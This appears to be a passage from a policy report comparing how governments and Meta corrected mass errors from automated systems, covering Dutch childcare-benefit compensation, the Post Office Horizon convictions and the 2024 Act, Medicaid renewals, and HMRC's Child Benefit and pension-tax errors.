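The fixed payment gave parents money years before the government could have calculated what it owed them. A year after the announcement, the recovery organisation had finished only 5,333 assessments. Parents also did not have to find old childcare invoices or prove that the department had caused a particular loss, which mattered because the department's files were incomplete.

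The fixed €30,000 payment also gave many people far more than they had lost. In the earlier example, a proportional calculation leaves a parent owing €450, and the compensation formula gives €21,250 even after ten years of problems. The government accepted that paying without requiring proof would mean overpaying some people. For the worst-hit parents, such as those who had lost a home, €30,000 was too little. It was only an advance, and the rest depended on an assessment for which nearly 70,000 people were waiting.

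It's hard to tell how many applicants registered because of the fixed payment. Registrations more than doubled after April 2021, and about 25,800 applicants were not recognised as victims. The recovery organisation received 277 objections from people who had been refused and either had no children or had never received childcare benefit. But publicity about the scandal would also have brought in victims, and many of the later applicants were eventually recognised.

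In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The figure came from seven people closely involved in the assessments, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC also saw internal emails and memos, and reported that senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings about the problem, which delayed help for real victims. If the figure is right, nearly half of the 43,753 recognised parents should not have qualified, and those parents received at least €600 million in total.

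Much of the dispute concerns missing decision records. The department had often cut a parent's benefit to zero after the parent apparently failed to answer a letter. If the department could not later show that it had sent the letter, the assessor might conclude that the department had stopped the benefit without examining the case, which could be enough to recognise the parent as a victim. Michigan's agency also decided in people's favour when evidence was missing. But in the Dutch case, mailing records that later became available suggested that the department had sent some of the letters.

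Palmen called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. The mailing records show that the department sent a standard letter, but not whether the parent replied or how the department handled the reply. A parent could also qualify on several grounds, and the recovery organisation did not record a missing letter as a separate ground. Palmen therefore argues that only a complete new assessment, including the parent's account, could show who had been wrongly recognised as a victim. She refuses to carry one out because it would cause great anxiety and further delay, and because the government promised at the start not to reopen a finding that someone was a victim.

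The case for keeping that promise is strong, because people have spent the money and a second round of official demands would repeat part of the original harm. But Palmen's objections do not rule out studying a few hundred randomly chosen files, with a guarantee that no parent would lose anything. The estimate would be uncertain without the parents' accounts, but still better than relying on anonymous insiders. It could also help the government decide how to handle the remaining claims, since parents who were wrongly recognised can also apply for compensation for further losses.

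The fixed payment might have saved more work if more parents had been willing to forgo a full assessment. They had little reason to, because an assessment could raise the €30,000 but not reduce it, and was the only way to claim further losses. Only 3,337 parents declined one after receiving the money. Australia's much smaller flat payments for income apportionment, by contrast, required people to give up their legal claims over the debt.

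About 23,200 other recognised parents went through the full assessment and ended up with no more than €30,000. Up to 14,740 of them may have needed the assessment to gain recognition. The other parents, at least 8,400, had already received the fixed payment. The assessment gave them no more money, although it did give them an explanation and the right to claim further loss. The government could have let parents claim further loss directly after the first check and given those with the largest debts priority for assessment. Parents with small losses could then have kept the €30,000 without taking up caseworkers' time.

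## The Post Office Horizon convictions: reversal by Act of Parliament

On 24 May 2024 the UK Parliament quashed several hundred criminal convictions without a judge re-examining any of them. The people convicted had run or worked in post offices, and much of the evidence against them came from Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system. Horizon calculated how much money a branch should have, but it made no decisions about people. Managers demanded repayment, Post Office lawyers prosecuted, and courts convicted. Because they treated Horizon's figure as proof, a fault in the software could largely determine the outcome.

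### From a software fault to a conviction

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run a post office under contract, often inside a shop. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, in their branches. It recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock should be on the premises. If staff counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall.

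A Horizon fault could create a shortfall where no money was missing. In October 2015, a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, received £8,000 in cash. The screen failed to close, the user pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts showed £32,000 arriving, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Fujitsu then searched five years of records and found 112 duplicates of this kind, which shows that it was technically possible to search past records for other cases of a known fault.

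The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office held them liable for almost any shortfall they could not explain. Horizon gave them no way to record that they disputed a figure, and they had to accept the figure before the branch could start a new accounting period. Many paid from savings or borrowed. Others could not pay, feared losing the branch, and recorded cash they did not have. When auditors arrived, that entry supported a charge of false accounting, even if the original shortfall had never existed.

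The Post Office could bring prosecutions itself, which made it the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor in the same case. It prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters between 2000 and 2014, about one a week, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform organisation JUSTICE.

### How the cases stayed separate

Staff on the Post Office's helpline often told sub-postmasters that nobody else had the problem. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge on condition that she did not blame Horizon.

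The Post Office also failed to disclose faults it knew about. In 2010 a bug in a new version of Horizon made discrepancies disappear from the screen at about 60 branches while they remained in the Post Office's central accounts. According to notes from a meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff, news of the bug could damage confidence in Horizon and affect current legal cases. Days before the trial of Seema Misra that October, the Post Office's criminal lawyers received a Fujitsu report on the bug but did not pass it to her defence. Misra had used the older version, so this bug did not cause her shortfall, but knowing about it would have helped her challenge the prosecution's claim that the system was reliable. The court sent her to prison for theft while she was pregnant.

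In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had not told courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office had outside solicitors review only its prosecutions since 2010, which left out Horizon's first decade. Lawyers for people appealing their convictions did not see the barrister's advice until November 2020.

A rule of evidence made concealment more damaging. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had recommended abolishing this requirement because it was hard to satisfy for complex systems and did little to prevent common errors such as bad data entry. Parliament abolished it just as Horizon was reaching the branches, and courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence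 that it was not.

A defendant could rebut the presumption, but the best evidence would have been Fujitsu's error logs or similar complaints from other branches. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the logs, and helpline staff were telling callers that there were no other complaints.

### Case-by-case correction

Sub-postmasters overcame this isolation when 555 of them, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together, which let their lawyers obtain documents about the system as a whole. According to JUSTICE, the High Court found in December 2019 that Horizon contained numerous bugs and that there was a material risk they had caused the shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal costs and the litigation funder's share left only about £20,000 for each claimant.

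A civil judgment could not quash a conviction, so people who had been convicted still had to appeal. A Crown Court quashed six convictions in December 2020. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal considered another 42 and quashed 39. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew, making the trials unfair and the prosecutions an abuse of the courts' process. The court did not have to establish that a particular bug had caused each shortfall.

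That reasoning applied to many other convictions, but it did not reverse them. People who had already lost an appeal, or had pleaded guilty in a magistrates' court, had to apply to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), as the CCRC's *39 convictions quashed in Post Office cases* explained. The CCRC is an independent body that can send possible miscarriages of justice to the appeal courts. The CCRC's *Complexities of Post Office Horizon referrals set out* gives two reasons why it could not refer all the cases together:

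- The Court of Appeal would quash a conviction only if Horizon data had been essential to it, so someone had to examine the evidence in each case. In some, the CCRC decided that the conviction had nothing to do with Horizon.
- An appeal needs someone to pursue it. The CCRC contacted more than 300 people in 18 months, but could not act for those who did not reply or did not want to go back to court.

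By then it had referred 68 cases. In spring 2024 the Solicitors Journal's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little to salvage* put the number of convictions quashed at under 100, or about 2.5 a month from December 2020. At that rate, the courts would have needed another 20 years to deal with the convictions that Parliament later quashed, assuming everyone had appealed.

### What the 2024 Act quashed

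In January 2024 a television drama about Bates and the other sub-postmasters caused a public outcry, and within days the government promised legislation. The *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* (2024) quashed a conviction in England and Wales if it met all of these conditions:

- The alleged offence took place at least partly between 23 September 1996 and 31 December 2018.
- The charge was theft, fraud, false accounting, handling stolen goods, money laundering or a related offence, such as an attempt.
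- The person was running or working in a post office, and the alleged offence was connected with that work.
- The post office was using Horizon at the time, in any version except the most recent.
- The Post Office or the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor, brought the case.
- The Court of Appeal had not dismissed an appeal against the conviction or refused permission for one.

None of the conditions required the case to have involved Horizon evidence. The Act therefore reversed convictions as a group, whereas the Court of Appeal's test had required reviewing each case again. The Act set similar conditions for Northern Ireland, referring to that region's own prosecutors.

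The Act quashed the convictions automatically when it came into force, whether or not anyone had asked, and the law treats them as if a court had quashed them on appeal. The government then had to take all reasonable steps to identify the people concerned, notify them or their representatives, and tell the courts to change their records. Anyone could suggest the name of someone affected. The Act also required police to delete cautions, which are formal warnings for an admitted offence, if the offence met the same description.

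In Australia, by contrast, people convicted on miscalculated welfare debts still have to start their own appeals.

### The people it left out

People who had already lost in the Court of Appeal kept their convictions, including the three who lost in April 2021. They can appeal again but must meet the court's stricter test. Someone with an identical case who had never appealed was cleared automatically, so appealing early could leave a person worse off. The government accepted this to avoid having Parliament overrule the Court of Appeal's decisions.

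The Act covers only cases brought by certain prosecutors, which excludes sub-postmasters prosecuted by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The DWP prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters over alleged benefit fraud, with support from the Post Office, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The government announced a review of these prosecutions in February 2025. On 26 November 2026, MPs tabled a motion, UK Parliament's *Prosecutions of postmasters review* (2026), complaining that the government had still not appointed a reviewer.

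Scotland has its own legal system and passed a separate Act. By February 2026, officials there had assessed 100 cases and identified 64 quashed convictions, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation*.

### Identifying people after quashing their convictions

The Ministry of Justice began with records from the Post Office and the Crown Prosecution Service. Its *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) lists 944 possible cases, of which 40 had too little data for officials to trace a conviction.

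By late October 2025 the ministry had assessed 1,002 people and found that 611 had at least one quashed conviction. It had notified 574 of them. The other 37 had received no official letter, 17 months after Parliament cleared them. Another 390 people did not qualify. These figures come from a summary of the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026), which also mentions 29 people whom the ministry identified as qualifying only after an initial assessment. The conditions were designed to leave no room for judgment, but officials still got some cases wrong at first, so people who are refused need a way to challenge the decision.

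The Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *Post Office (Horizon system) Offences Act 2024* (2024) reported that 12 people there had had their convictions quashed by September 2024. Adding these to the English, Welsh and Scottish figures gives about 690 people cleared by legislation. *The Overturned Conviction Scheme*, part of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, says the courts had cleared 111 of those who claimed redress under an earlier scheme.

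### Objections to the Act

Many lawyers objected that deciding guilt is a job for the courts. The Solicitors Journal called Parliament's direct reversal of convictions an unprecedented constitutional shift. If legislators can quash convictions after a television drama, they might later do so for political allies or put pressure on judges in other cases.

The government replied in the explanatory notes to the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* that the measure was wholly exceptional and set no constitutional precedent. According to the notes, officials also have no discretion over whom the Act covers, which is a useful safeguard because it prevents a minister from choosing whom to clear. The assurance about precedent is weaker because no Parliament can stop a later one from passing a similar Act.

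The other objection was that the Act would exonerate guilty people. In January 2024 the Post Office's chief executive told the government that, on the evidence it held, the Post Office would be bound to oppose appeals in 369 cases. Its outside lawyers thought that most of the people who had not yet appealed were probably guilty. Even if all 369 were among the 611 people later identified in England and Wales, this would show only that the Post Office expected to oppose their appeals, not that they were guilty. The Post Office had failed for years to investigate or disclose Horizon's faults, and in many cases it had never obtained the detailed transaction data needed to check a shortfall.

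Ministers accepted that some guilty people would benefit, but argued that re-examining every case would take years and that many victims no longer trusted the courts enough to appeal. To claim compensation, people with quashed convictions must sign a statement that they did not commit the offence, and they could be prosecuted for fraud if it is false. This may deter some guilty people from claiming, but their convictions remain quashed.

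The case for the Act seems stronger than the case against it. The unfairness the Court of Appeal found came mainly from how the Post Office had prosecuted, which was much the same across hundreds of cases. A criminal court should also acquit when it cannot be sure of guilt, so missing evidence counts in the defendant's favour. The argument would be much weaker for convictions that rested on confessions unconnected with a shortfall or on witnesses who saw a theft, but the Act quashed those as well if they met its conditions.

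### Redress in 2026

In its first volume, published in July 2025, the inquiry found that the Post Office and its advisers had too often been needlessly adversarial in difficult, high-value claims, which reduced the settlements. It recommended free legal advice for claimants, redress for close relatives, and a permanent public body to run compensation schemes in future scandals. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, also describes a slow, adversarial process, and blames the Post Office's approach more than its lawyers.

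Quashing a conviction did not pay anyone automatically. People had to apply to one of several schemes, depending on what had happened to them. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) gives the position for the main ones:

| Scheme | For whom | Paid | Full claims settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | People who had to cover shortfalls | £1,026 million | 12,260 of 14,609 |
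| Group Litigation Order Scheme | Members of Bates's group without convictions | £235 million | 457 of 486 |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People with quashed convictions | £319 million | 505 of 535 |

Including a closed scheme for people cleared by the courts and an appeals scheme, compensation totalled about £1.666 billion for more than 13,300 claimants. By October, the total had passed £1.7 billion (Lloyd, 2026, *Post Office scandal*).

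People cleared by the Act can take a flat payment of £600,000 or ask for an individual assessment. The convictions scheme has paid an average of about £590,000 on each of 540 interim claims, so most claimants have probably taken the flat payment. In the shortfall scheme, more than 9,300 people have accepted fixed awards, usually of £75,000. The fixed awards settled so many cases partly because claimants had to choose between a fixed award and an assessment, whereas the Dutch parents could take €30,000 and still have a full assessment.

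Some people have not claimed, even though £600,000 is available. Legislation cleared roughly 690 people, but there have been only 540 interim claims, some of them from people cleared by the courts. Some of those who have not claimed have died, and officials may not have found the rest. Lloyd reports that people who were wrongly prosecuted have until summer 2027 to apply. In the shortfall scheme, the Post Office was still assessing 1,326 claims at the end of July. A parliamentary committee had urged ministers in June to clear the remaining claims by the end of the year, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

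### Convictions linked to earlier software

Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture. Stephen Marston, a sub-postmaster in Bury, began using it in 1996 and soon had unexplained shortfalls of £5,000 to £10,000. He used about £23,000 of his savings to cover them, then inflated the cash figures in his weekly reports. He pleaded guilty to theft and false accounting after hearing that this might keep him out of prison.

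The government later hired the consultancy Kroll, which found a reasonable likelihood that Capture could create shortfalls. But the 2024 Act covers only Horizon, so people convicted on evidence from Capture still depend on individual appeals. When the CCRC referred Marston's conviction to the Court of Appeal, it had received 37 applications about convictions from before Horizon. It had referred three, rejected eight and was reviewing 25. The remaining application turned out to involve Horizon, so the Act had already quashed the conviction.

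The first Capture referral concerned Patricia Owen, who was convicted of theft in 1998. Her solicitors had obtained an expert report in 1997 that identified several faults in the software. She died in 2003, and her family applied on her behalf, according to the CCRC. The CCRC says another referral, Gareth Snow's, involves a third Post Office system, which handled automated payments.

Computer Weekly's Flinders reports that the Post Office is contesting all three appeals, although its chairman told MPs that legislation should overturn these convictions together. The parties agreed a timetable to have the cases ready for a hearing in October 2026 (Post Office Scandal's *Court of Appeal Capture (and APT) directions hearing*). In November the CCRC referred a third Capture conviction, according to a headline on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*. The government has announced an investigation into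 other software from before Horizon.

Compensation has moved faster than the appeals. A scheme for people who had shortfalls because of Capture opened in October 2025 and had paid more than £8.5 million by the end of July 2026, according to *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

### The presumption that computers work properly

The 2024 Act dealt with past convictions but did not change the presumption about computer evidence that had helped to produce them. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming that presumption. It wanted to distinguish evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's calculated balances, from routine digital material such as text messages and photographs, because requiring proof that every phone had worked properly could overwhelm the courts.

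The pre-2000 rule might not have protected many sub-postmasters, because the Post Office had a Fujitsu expert willing to vouch for Horizon, and its own staff believed, or said they believed, that the system was reliable. A duty to disclose known bugs, error logs and similar complaints would address the problem more directly than restoring the rule, since defendants could then see that other people had reported the same fault.

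## Corrections made without an appeal: Medicaid renewals, UK Child Benefit and pensioners' tax

Some sub-postmasters had to win in court before Parliament cleared the others. In three recent cases, governments corrected a shared error without waiting for anyone to win an appeal. Starting in 2023, US states restored Medicaid coverage to about 420,000 people. In late 2025, the UK tax authority restarted Child Benefit payments to thousands of parents it had wrongly suspected of emigrating. In September 2026, it promised about 3.2 million pensioners refunds averaging £6.

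### Medicaid renewals tested by household

US states run Medicaid under federal rules and normally check once a year that each person still qualifies. During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they removed nobody. Enrolment grew from 63.8 million in February 2020 to 86.2 million three years later, according to *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. From April 2023 states could remove people again, and they began rechecking everyone.

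A renewal has up to three steps:

1. The state consults data it already holds, such as wage records, and renews anyone who still qualifies without contacting them.
2. If the data do not settle the matter, the state sends a form asking for the missing information.
3. If nobody returns the form, the state ends the person's cover. It has not found the person ineligible, only failed to get an answer.

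The law requires states to carry out the first step separately for each person, but in many states the software applied it to the whole household. The error mainly harmed children, because they qualify at higher incomes than adults. The median income limit for children is 255% of the federal poverty level, while most states set the limit for adults at 133% or lower.

For example, suppose a parent and child lived on 200% of the poverty level in a state with those limits. The state could tell from its data that the child qualified, so it should have renewed the child's cover and written only about the parent. Instead, the software sent a form covering both, and both lost their cover if the form was not returned. A parent who knew they now earned too much for Medicaid might have seen little reason to reply.

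The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees state Medicaid programs, found the fault by investigating several states' automatic renewals, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023). CMS had more information than usual because Congress had required states to report monthly on renewals and removals.

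On 30 August 2023 CMS wrote to every state. The letter, CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), gave them two weeks to test their software and report the result. Any state with the fault had to:

- stop removing people for failing to reply where the fault might have affected them;
- restore cover to everyone it had wrongly removed, from the date of removal and without asking for proof that they qualified;
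- tell them about the change and explain how to get unpaid medical bills covered;
- prevent further wrongful removals until it had repaired the software, for instance by checking households by hand or suspending renewals.

If a state could not quickly work out which members of a household it had wrongly removed, it had to restore them all. CMS accepted that some ineligible adults would get their cover back, so that eligible children would not have to wait for better records. States that did not comply could lose the extra pandemic funding and be fined.

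### How many people regained cover

On 21 September, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that 30 states, counting the District of Columbia, had reported the fault and that nearly 500,000 people would regain cover. These figures were preliminary, published three weeks after the letter. GAO later put the number of states at 29. One fixed the problem before anyone lost cover, and in the other 28 it had affected about 420,000 people. CMS told GAO that states had reinstated all of them by January 2024. The later count is probably more reliable because states had by then identified and reinstated those affected.

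Fifteen states reinstated fewer than 5,000 people each, and two reinstated more than 50,000. Lieb (2023) reported in *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people after computer errors* that New York had wrongly removed about 70,000 people in three months, 41,000 of them children, and gave them another twelve months of cover. Staff there would check households by hand until contractors could repair the software.

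Several state officials said they had not known they were breaking the rules. "It was never clear that this was against the rule," said Cindy Beane, who ran West Virginia's programme. Illinois had deliberately programmed its system to test households because officials there read the federal guidance that way. Appeals would have been a poor way to find this error, because a parent who had not returned a form would probably blame the missing form and would not know that the state already had enough information to renew the child's coverage.

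The correction had two gaps. The count covers only people removed after April 2023, although the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Reveals States Are Incorrectly Processing Ex Parte Renewals* (2023) argues that the same fault had probably been wrongly removing people for a decade. CMS also relied on states to test their own systems, and only for one fault. Texas reported that it tested people individually, but CMS later found that other system errors there had ended cover for about 100,000 eligible people. Some had returned their forms, but the system removed them without processing the replies. Outside groups had alerted CMS to the problem.

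Restoring cover from the date of removal let Medicaid pay for treatment people had already received, but could not help a child whose parents had put off seeing a doctor because they thought they would have to pay. The software repairs took much longer than the reinstatements. In April 2024 some states were still checking household members by hand, and a later CMS bulletin set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for every state to comply with all the renewal rules.

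### Child Benefit and the flights home

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK to receive it, but some move abroad without telling HMRC. To find them, HMRC asked the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, to compare its travel records with the list of claimants and identify anyone who seemed to have been away for at least twelve weeks.

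The records came mainly from information that airlines collect before departure, and could include people who had booked a flight but never boarded. They also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came back by ferry or train seemed never to have returned. Parents in Northern Ireland often fly home to Dublin and cross the land border, where nobody records their arrival.

HMRC knew that the travel data could not prove where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked each match against payroll tax records and dropped the case if the parent still had a job in the UK. This removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 parents and asked them for evidence. It found 61% of them ineligible, a higher rate than in its other Child Benefit checks. But 1,411 eligible parents temporarily lost their payments.

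The wider rollout began in August 2025. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, describes three changes:

- HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available, and it considered the check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them.
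- It sent parents who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Nobody had tested the form on claimants.
- The travel data now covered five years instead of one. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had started. It increased the risk of flagging a parent over an absence that had ended before the child was born.

Staff had agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025, without formally assessing the risks. A government board had approved the data sharing based on the pilot, but HMRC did not tell it about the changes. The board's rules did not require HMRC to do so, although the board said it would have expected to hear about major changes.

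By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 parents. The suspension letter gave them a month to prove that they lived in the UK, and HMRC would end the benefit if they did not reply. HMRC asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. A family that had never boarded its flight had no return ticket to send. According to the Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026), one family had missed a flight to Italy because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

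HMRC had expected eligible parents to face a "small additional administrational burden". At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children would also go without about £180 during a four-week suspension.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff made each decision to suspend payments. But without the payroll check, staff had little information about where a parent lived other than the match, so the software largely determined whose payments stopped. MiDAS had much the same effect when Michigan's staff processed its fraud cases.

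### How HMRC noticed and what it did

HMRC had no measure of how the rollout was affecting parents, but it counted their phone calls, which rose from 403 in the week beginning 22 September to 2,156 in the week beginning 13 October. Calls grew faster than the number of open cases, which was also rising. The complaint figures didn't show the problem because HMRC tracked them for Child Benefit as a whole, where complaints from a few thousand parents made little difference to the total.

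From mid-October, the Guardian and the Irish investigative website The Detail reported on parents whom HMRC had wrongly accused of leaving. MPs also raised the problem. HMRC told the auditors that it had recognised at about this time that it needed to act. Even so, it opened 5,240 cases in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. It stopped opening cases at the end of the month.

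HMRC then trained the temporary staff to do a simpler version of the payroll check, and they ran it on the open cases. By mid-November, HMRC had restarted payments to 5,327 parents without asking them for anything more. Other parents could confirm by phone that they lived in the UK instead of sending documents. HMRC also apologised, allowed four more weeks for replies and repaid the benefit that eligible parents had missed.

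HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave the results as of 27 July in a letter of 2 September 2026 to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. About 14,400 of the parents were eligible and 9,300 were not, and about 100 cases were still open. HMRC had therefore wrongly suspended payments in about 61% of the closed cases.

Other published figures differ. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that more than 17,000 families had their payments wrongly suspended, and HMRC had told MPs that 71% of the parents were eligible. HMRC corrected its figures in March 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* mentions just over 8,000 eligible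 parents, a figure that seems to leave out those cleared by the late payroll check.

Even the final figures are uncertain. HMRC accepted parents' word by phone, which probably let some ineligible people keep the benefit. It also ended payments to parents who never replied, some of whom may have been eligible. The number it counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July, largely because people asked it to reconsider.

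The missing payroll check explains only part of the harm. The check cleared 5,327 parents, about 37% of those who were eligible. Even if HMRC had run it first, it would still have suspended payments to the other 9,000 or so, because it stopped the money before asking any questions. When HMRC resumed the exercise in March 2026, it gave parents a month to reply before suspending anything. It also restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail data, and left out people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to the Republic of Ireland. Of the 826 parents it had investigated in Northern Ireland, 744 (90%) had been eligible.

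By April 2026 HMRC had paid only 51 parents compensation beyond their missed payments, a total of £3,200, or about £63 each. It told the auditors that complaints and compensation had remained low, but parents had to complain and show financial loss or distress to receive compensation. Someone who had borrowed from a relative for a few weeks might well decide that more forms were not worth the trouble.

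### One week of pension at the wrong rate

The state pension goes up every April. HMRC's practice is to tax a year's pension as one week at the old rate and 51 weeks at the new one. Its systems instead counted all 52 weeks at the new rate.

In 2025–26, for example, the full new state pension rose from £221.20 to £230.25 a week. The taxable amount should have been £221.20 + (51 × £230.25), or £11,963.95. HMRC's systems used 52 × £230.25, or £11,973.00. The £9.05 difference costs a 20% taxpayer an extra £1.81.

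Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on State Pensions taxation, dated 1 July 2026* (2026) summarises HMRC's letter to Parliament explaining the error. The error began with a change to HMRC's payroll tax systems in 2010. The wrong amount later appeared in the figures HMRC filled in on pensioners' tax returns and in the bills it sent to some people who did not file a return.

Hardly anyone would appeal over £1.81, and HMRC's rules on small amounts also helped hide the error. HMRC does not automatically repay less than £9.99 or pursue underpayments below £49.99. These limits make sense for unrelated small discrepancies, which would cost more to correct than they are worth. But when one fault produces the same discrepancy every year for millions of people, the limits let the operator keep money it should never have collected.

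HMRC knew about the error long before it offered refunds. On 10 September 2025, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025) answered a parliamentary question about this calculation in *State Retirement Pensions*. He said that HMRC had become aware of it, that the difference in tax was about £5, and that those affected could call to have their figures changed. HMRC was therefore relying on each pensioner to notice the error.

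Newspapers began covering the story in spring 2026. In June pensioners still had to contact HMRC, and Antonia Stokes of the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which helps people who cannot afford tax advice, urged HMRC to correct the overcharges itself, according to GB News' *HMRC knowingly overcharged millions of Britons in income tax*. The July letter promised to correct future calculations, but pensioners still had to request refunds of past overcharges individually, as Ross Martin's *HMRC apologises for State Pension tax calculation error* explains.

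HMRC changed its position on 3 September, six days before its chief executive was due to appear before the Treasury Committee. In a second letter to the committee, Marks (2026) promised to find the people affected and repay them without their having to claim. About 3.2 million people would receive a total of £19.3 million, mostly by April 2027. HMRC had already put the fix in place for most pensioners on 25 August.

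The automatic refunds go back only to the 2020–21 tax year, because HMRC says it cannot use its data to correct earlier cases reliably and efficiently. Anyone who overpaid in the ten years before that must ask for a review and supply the evidence. Few people are likely to do so, because they would get back only a pound or two for each year.

### Why the press figures disagreed

Before the September letter, newspapers had published two very different estimates of how many pensioners HMRC had overcharged. IBTimes UK's *1.7 Million State Pensioners Affected By HMRC Error* (2026) put the number at 1.7 million. The Global Payroll Association's *More than 8 million pensioners potentially owed money from HMRC tax error* (2026) repeated a figure of up to 8.7 million people and £43.5 million in a single year.

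Both numbers are for larger groups than the people who overpaid. Flanagan reports in *Are you paying the right amount of tax on your state pension?*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?, that 8.7 million state pensioners pay income tax and 1.7 million of them file a tax return. The £43.5 million is 8.7 million multiplied by the minister's £5, which was also too high. HMRC later estimated the average loss at £1.76 a year on the full basic pension and £2.30 on the full new one.

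In its July letter, which covered only the 2024–25 tax year, HMRC counted 1.4 million people who had overpaid through the payroll system, up to 955,000 who had filed returns with the wrong figure, and about 760,000 who had received bills based on it. These add up to 3.1 million, close to the 3.2 million now due a refund for one or more years since 2020–21. The average refund of £6 equals about three years of overpayment.

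### What made these corrections fast or slow

| | Medicaid renewals | Child Benefit | Pensioners' tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the error ran | Possibly a decade | Under three months | Since 2010 |
| What triggered the correction | An investigation by the federal agency | Parents' calls, press reports and MPs | A parliamentary question, then press reports and MPs |
| Time to correct it | Under five months from the federal order | About ten weeks from mid-October for 93% of eligible parents | A year from the minister's answer to the promise of refunds |
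| Who had to act | Nobody, to regain cover | About 9,000 of 14,400 eligible parents | Nobody, for years since 2020–21 |

The pension error was the clearest of the three, since HMRC only had to compare its calculation with its own practice, but it took the longest to address once HMRC knew about it. The Child Benefit cases were harder because no calculation could show where a parent lived. HMRC dealt with them faster, perhaps because families were missing money they needed every week.

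The available records affected the form of each remedy more than when it began. HMRC used payroll data to clear 5,327 parents without their help, but self-employed parents do not appear in those data and had to provide their own evidence. Records also determined how many years of pensioners' tax HMRC would correct. In Medicaid, CMS made up for poor records by ordering states to restore coverage for whole households.

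An outside authority made the biggest difference in Medicaid. CMS could order every state to act and withhold money from those that refused, and most would otherwise have kept believing their software was correct. But CMS had overseen the same rules for years without noticing the fault, so its power helped only once it checked how states were applying them. The threat of losing money also does not ensure speed. Michigan faced a similar threat, but its review of unappealed fraud findings took much longer because staff had to re-examine each case.

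The pension refunds are the best evidence for the effect of publicity. HMRC acknowledged the error in September 2025 but told people to phone. It offered automatic refunds only after months of press coverage and with a parliamentary hearing approaching, although the error had not changed. HMRC may have needed some of that time to work out how to make the repayments. With Child Benefit, the press reports appeared while calls were already rising, so it is hard to say whether the reports or the calls made HMRC act.

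All three corrections were also fairly easy to make. States and HMRC could restart recently stopped cover and payments, and £19.3 million is a small sum for a tax authority. None of the corrections required overturning a court judgment or reconstructing earnings from twenty years earlier. People whose cases would have needed that kind of work, such as families who lost Medicaid before the pandemic and pensioners who overpaid in 2012, were largely left out.

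## Meta's image-matching system: upheld appeals that left the automatic rule in place

HMRC missed the complaints about its Child Benefit checks partly because it did not count them separately. Meta did track the appeals over a cartoon it had wrongly banned. Its reviewers upheld 210 of 215, and its software raised an alert. Yet Meta kept the cartoon on its list of images to remove automatically until the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, took up one user's case.

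### How a matching bank works

Meta calls such a list a Media Matching Service bank. A typical bank works as follows:

1. A human reviewer decides that an image breaks a rule and proposes it for the bank.
2. Software converts the image into a string of data called a hash, which serves as its fingerprint, and stores the hash.
3. The software compares other images on the platform with the stored hashes.
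4. When it finds a match, it takes the action that Meta has chosen for that bank.

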